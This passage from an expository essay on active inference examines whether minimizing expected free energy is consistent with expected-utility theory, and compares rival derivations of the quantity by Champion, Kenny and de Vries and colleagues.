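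Their experiments gave mixed results on whether 1 is the right weight. It earned the most reward in two of five environments, while a weight of 0.5 did best in the other three. In an environment where the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a success, the agent explored too much. But on an eight-by-eight grid, it succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for planning by reward alone. Planning only a few steps ahead may miss the later reward that an observation makes possible, so a bonus for information can be a good shortcut even when reward is the only goal.

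Whether valuing information for its own sake contradicts MEU depends on what can count as an outcome. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) notes that the expected free energy of a plan is not an expected sum of rewards, because information gain depends on the agent's beliefs. But Cooper and Velasquez treat it as a utility that depends on beliefs, and in that sense it is a case of widened inputs. A curious person may want to know something she will never use, and MEU can accommodate this if knowing is part of the outcome. This doesn't imply that everyone must be curious, or that one nat of information must be worth one unit of utility.

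Proponents sometimes make a stronger claim. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes minimizing expected free energy as optimal in the "dual sense" of Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design. But in the box example, if the agent wants only the prize, buying the test at 0.6 is a mistake, however good an experiment it is.

### Which expected free energy is basic?

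A derivation from more basic principles could give people who aren't curious a reason to minimize expected free energy. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examine whether four formulas that the literature treats as versions of the same quantity all follow from one definition. They compare two candidate definitions. Both add ambiguity to risk, but one measures risk over states, as in the formula given earlier, and the other measures it over observations.

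All four formulas can be derived from risk over observations, two of them only as upper bounds, but nobody has rigorously justified this starting point. Starting from risk over states can be justified by assuming that the agent will reach her preferred distribution of states, but this recovers only two of the formulas, not including the one with information gain.

Whether an agent's preferences are about states or observations can affect what she does. Suppose two rooms look and feel identical, but the air in one of them is harmful in a way she will never notice. She avoids that room if her preferences are about states, but doesn't care which room she is in if her preferences are about observations.

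She also cannot always combine preferences over states with preferences over observations. An example from Champion and colleagues has two states and two observations, and each state produces its own observation 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the target distribution gives the first observation a probability of 0.8. The matching probability x for the first state must satisfy 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8. This gives x = 2, so no distribution over states fits. Champion and colleagues stress that an agent with only one kind of preference avoids this problem, so it is more a threat to the link between the formulas than to any particular program.

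Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, questions the name "expected free energy" as well. Variational free energy measures how poorly an agent's beliefs and model account for what she has observed. Kenny shows that the standard formula for expected free energy is not the average of this quantity over future observations. The usual derivation relies on two approximations that together make states and observations independent. Observations would then carry no information about states, and the information gain that the derivation was supposed to produce would be zero.

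Without the approximations, the average comes to

D(q(s)‖p(s)) + H(o),

which is risk plus the entropy of the observations. The second term counts against visiting the cue in the maze, because the mouse can't predict what the cue will show. Kenny proposes minimizing the divergence alone, for which standard methods already exist. That leaves risk without ambiguity, much like the objective of Kuhn's bounded agent in partly observed problems.

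de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, take the opposite approach and derive the standard behaviour from variational free energy by adding to the agent's model. Besides her preferences, they give her "epistemic priors", which make a plan more probable if it keeps many future states open, and a state more probable if its observations are predictable. A further prior favours learning about the model's own parameters. Minimizing variational free energy then means minimizing the average expected free energy plus a complexity term, the cost of changing her beliefs. As in Ortega and Braun's theory, the solution is an exponential formula that gives better plans more probability, and de Vries and colleagues also connect the added cost with limited computing resources.

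The theorem shows that planning and perception can share one objective. But de Vries and colleagues choose the epistemic priors so that the extra terms add up to expected free energy. Someone who doubts that information is worth having for its own sake has the same reason to doubt those priors.
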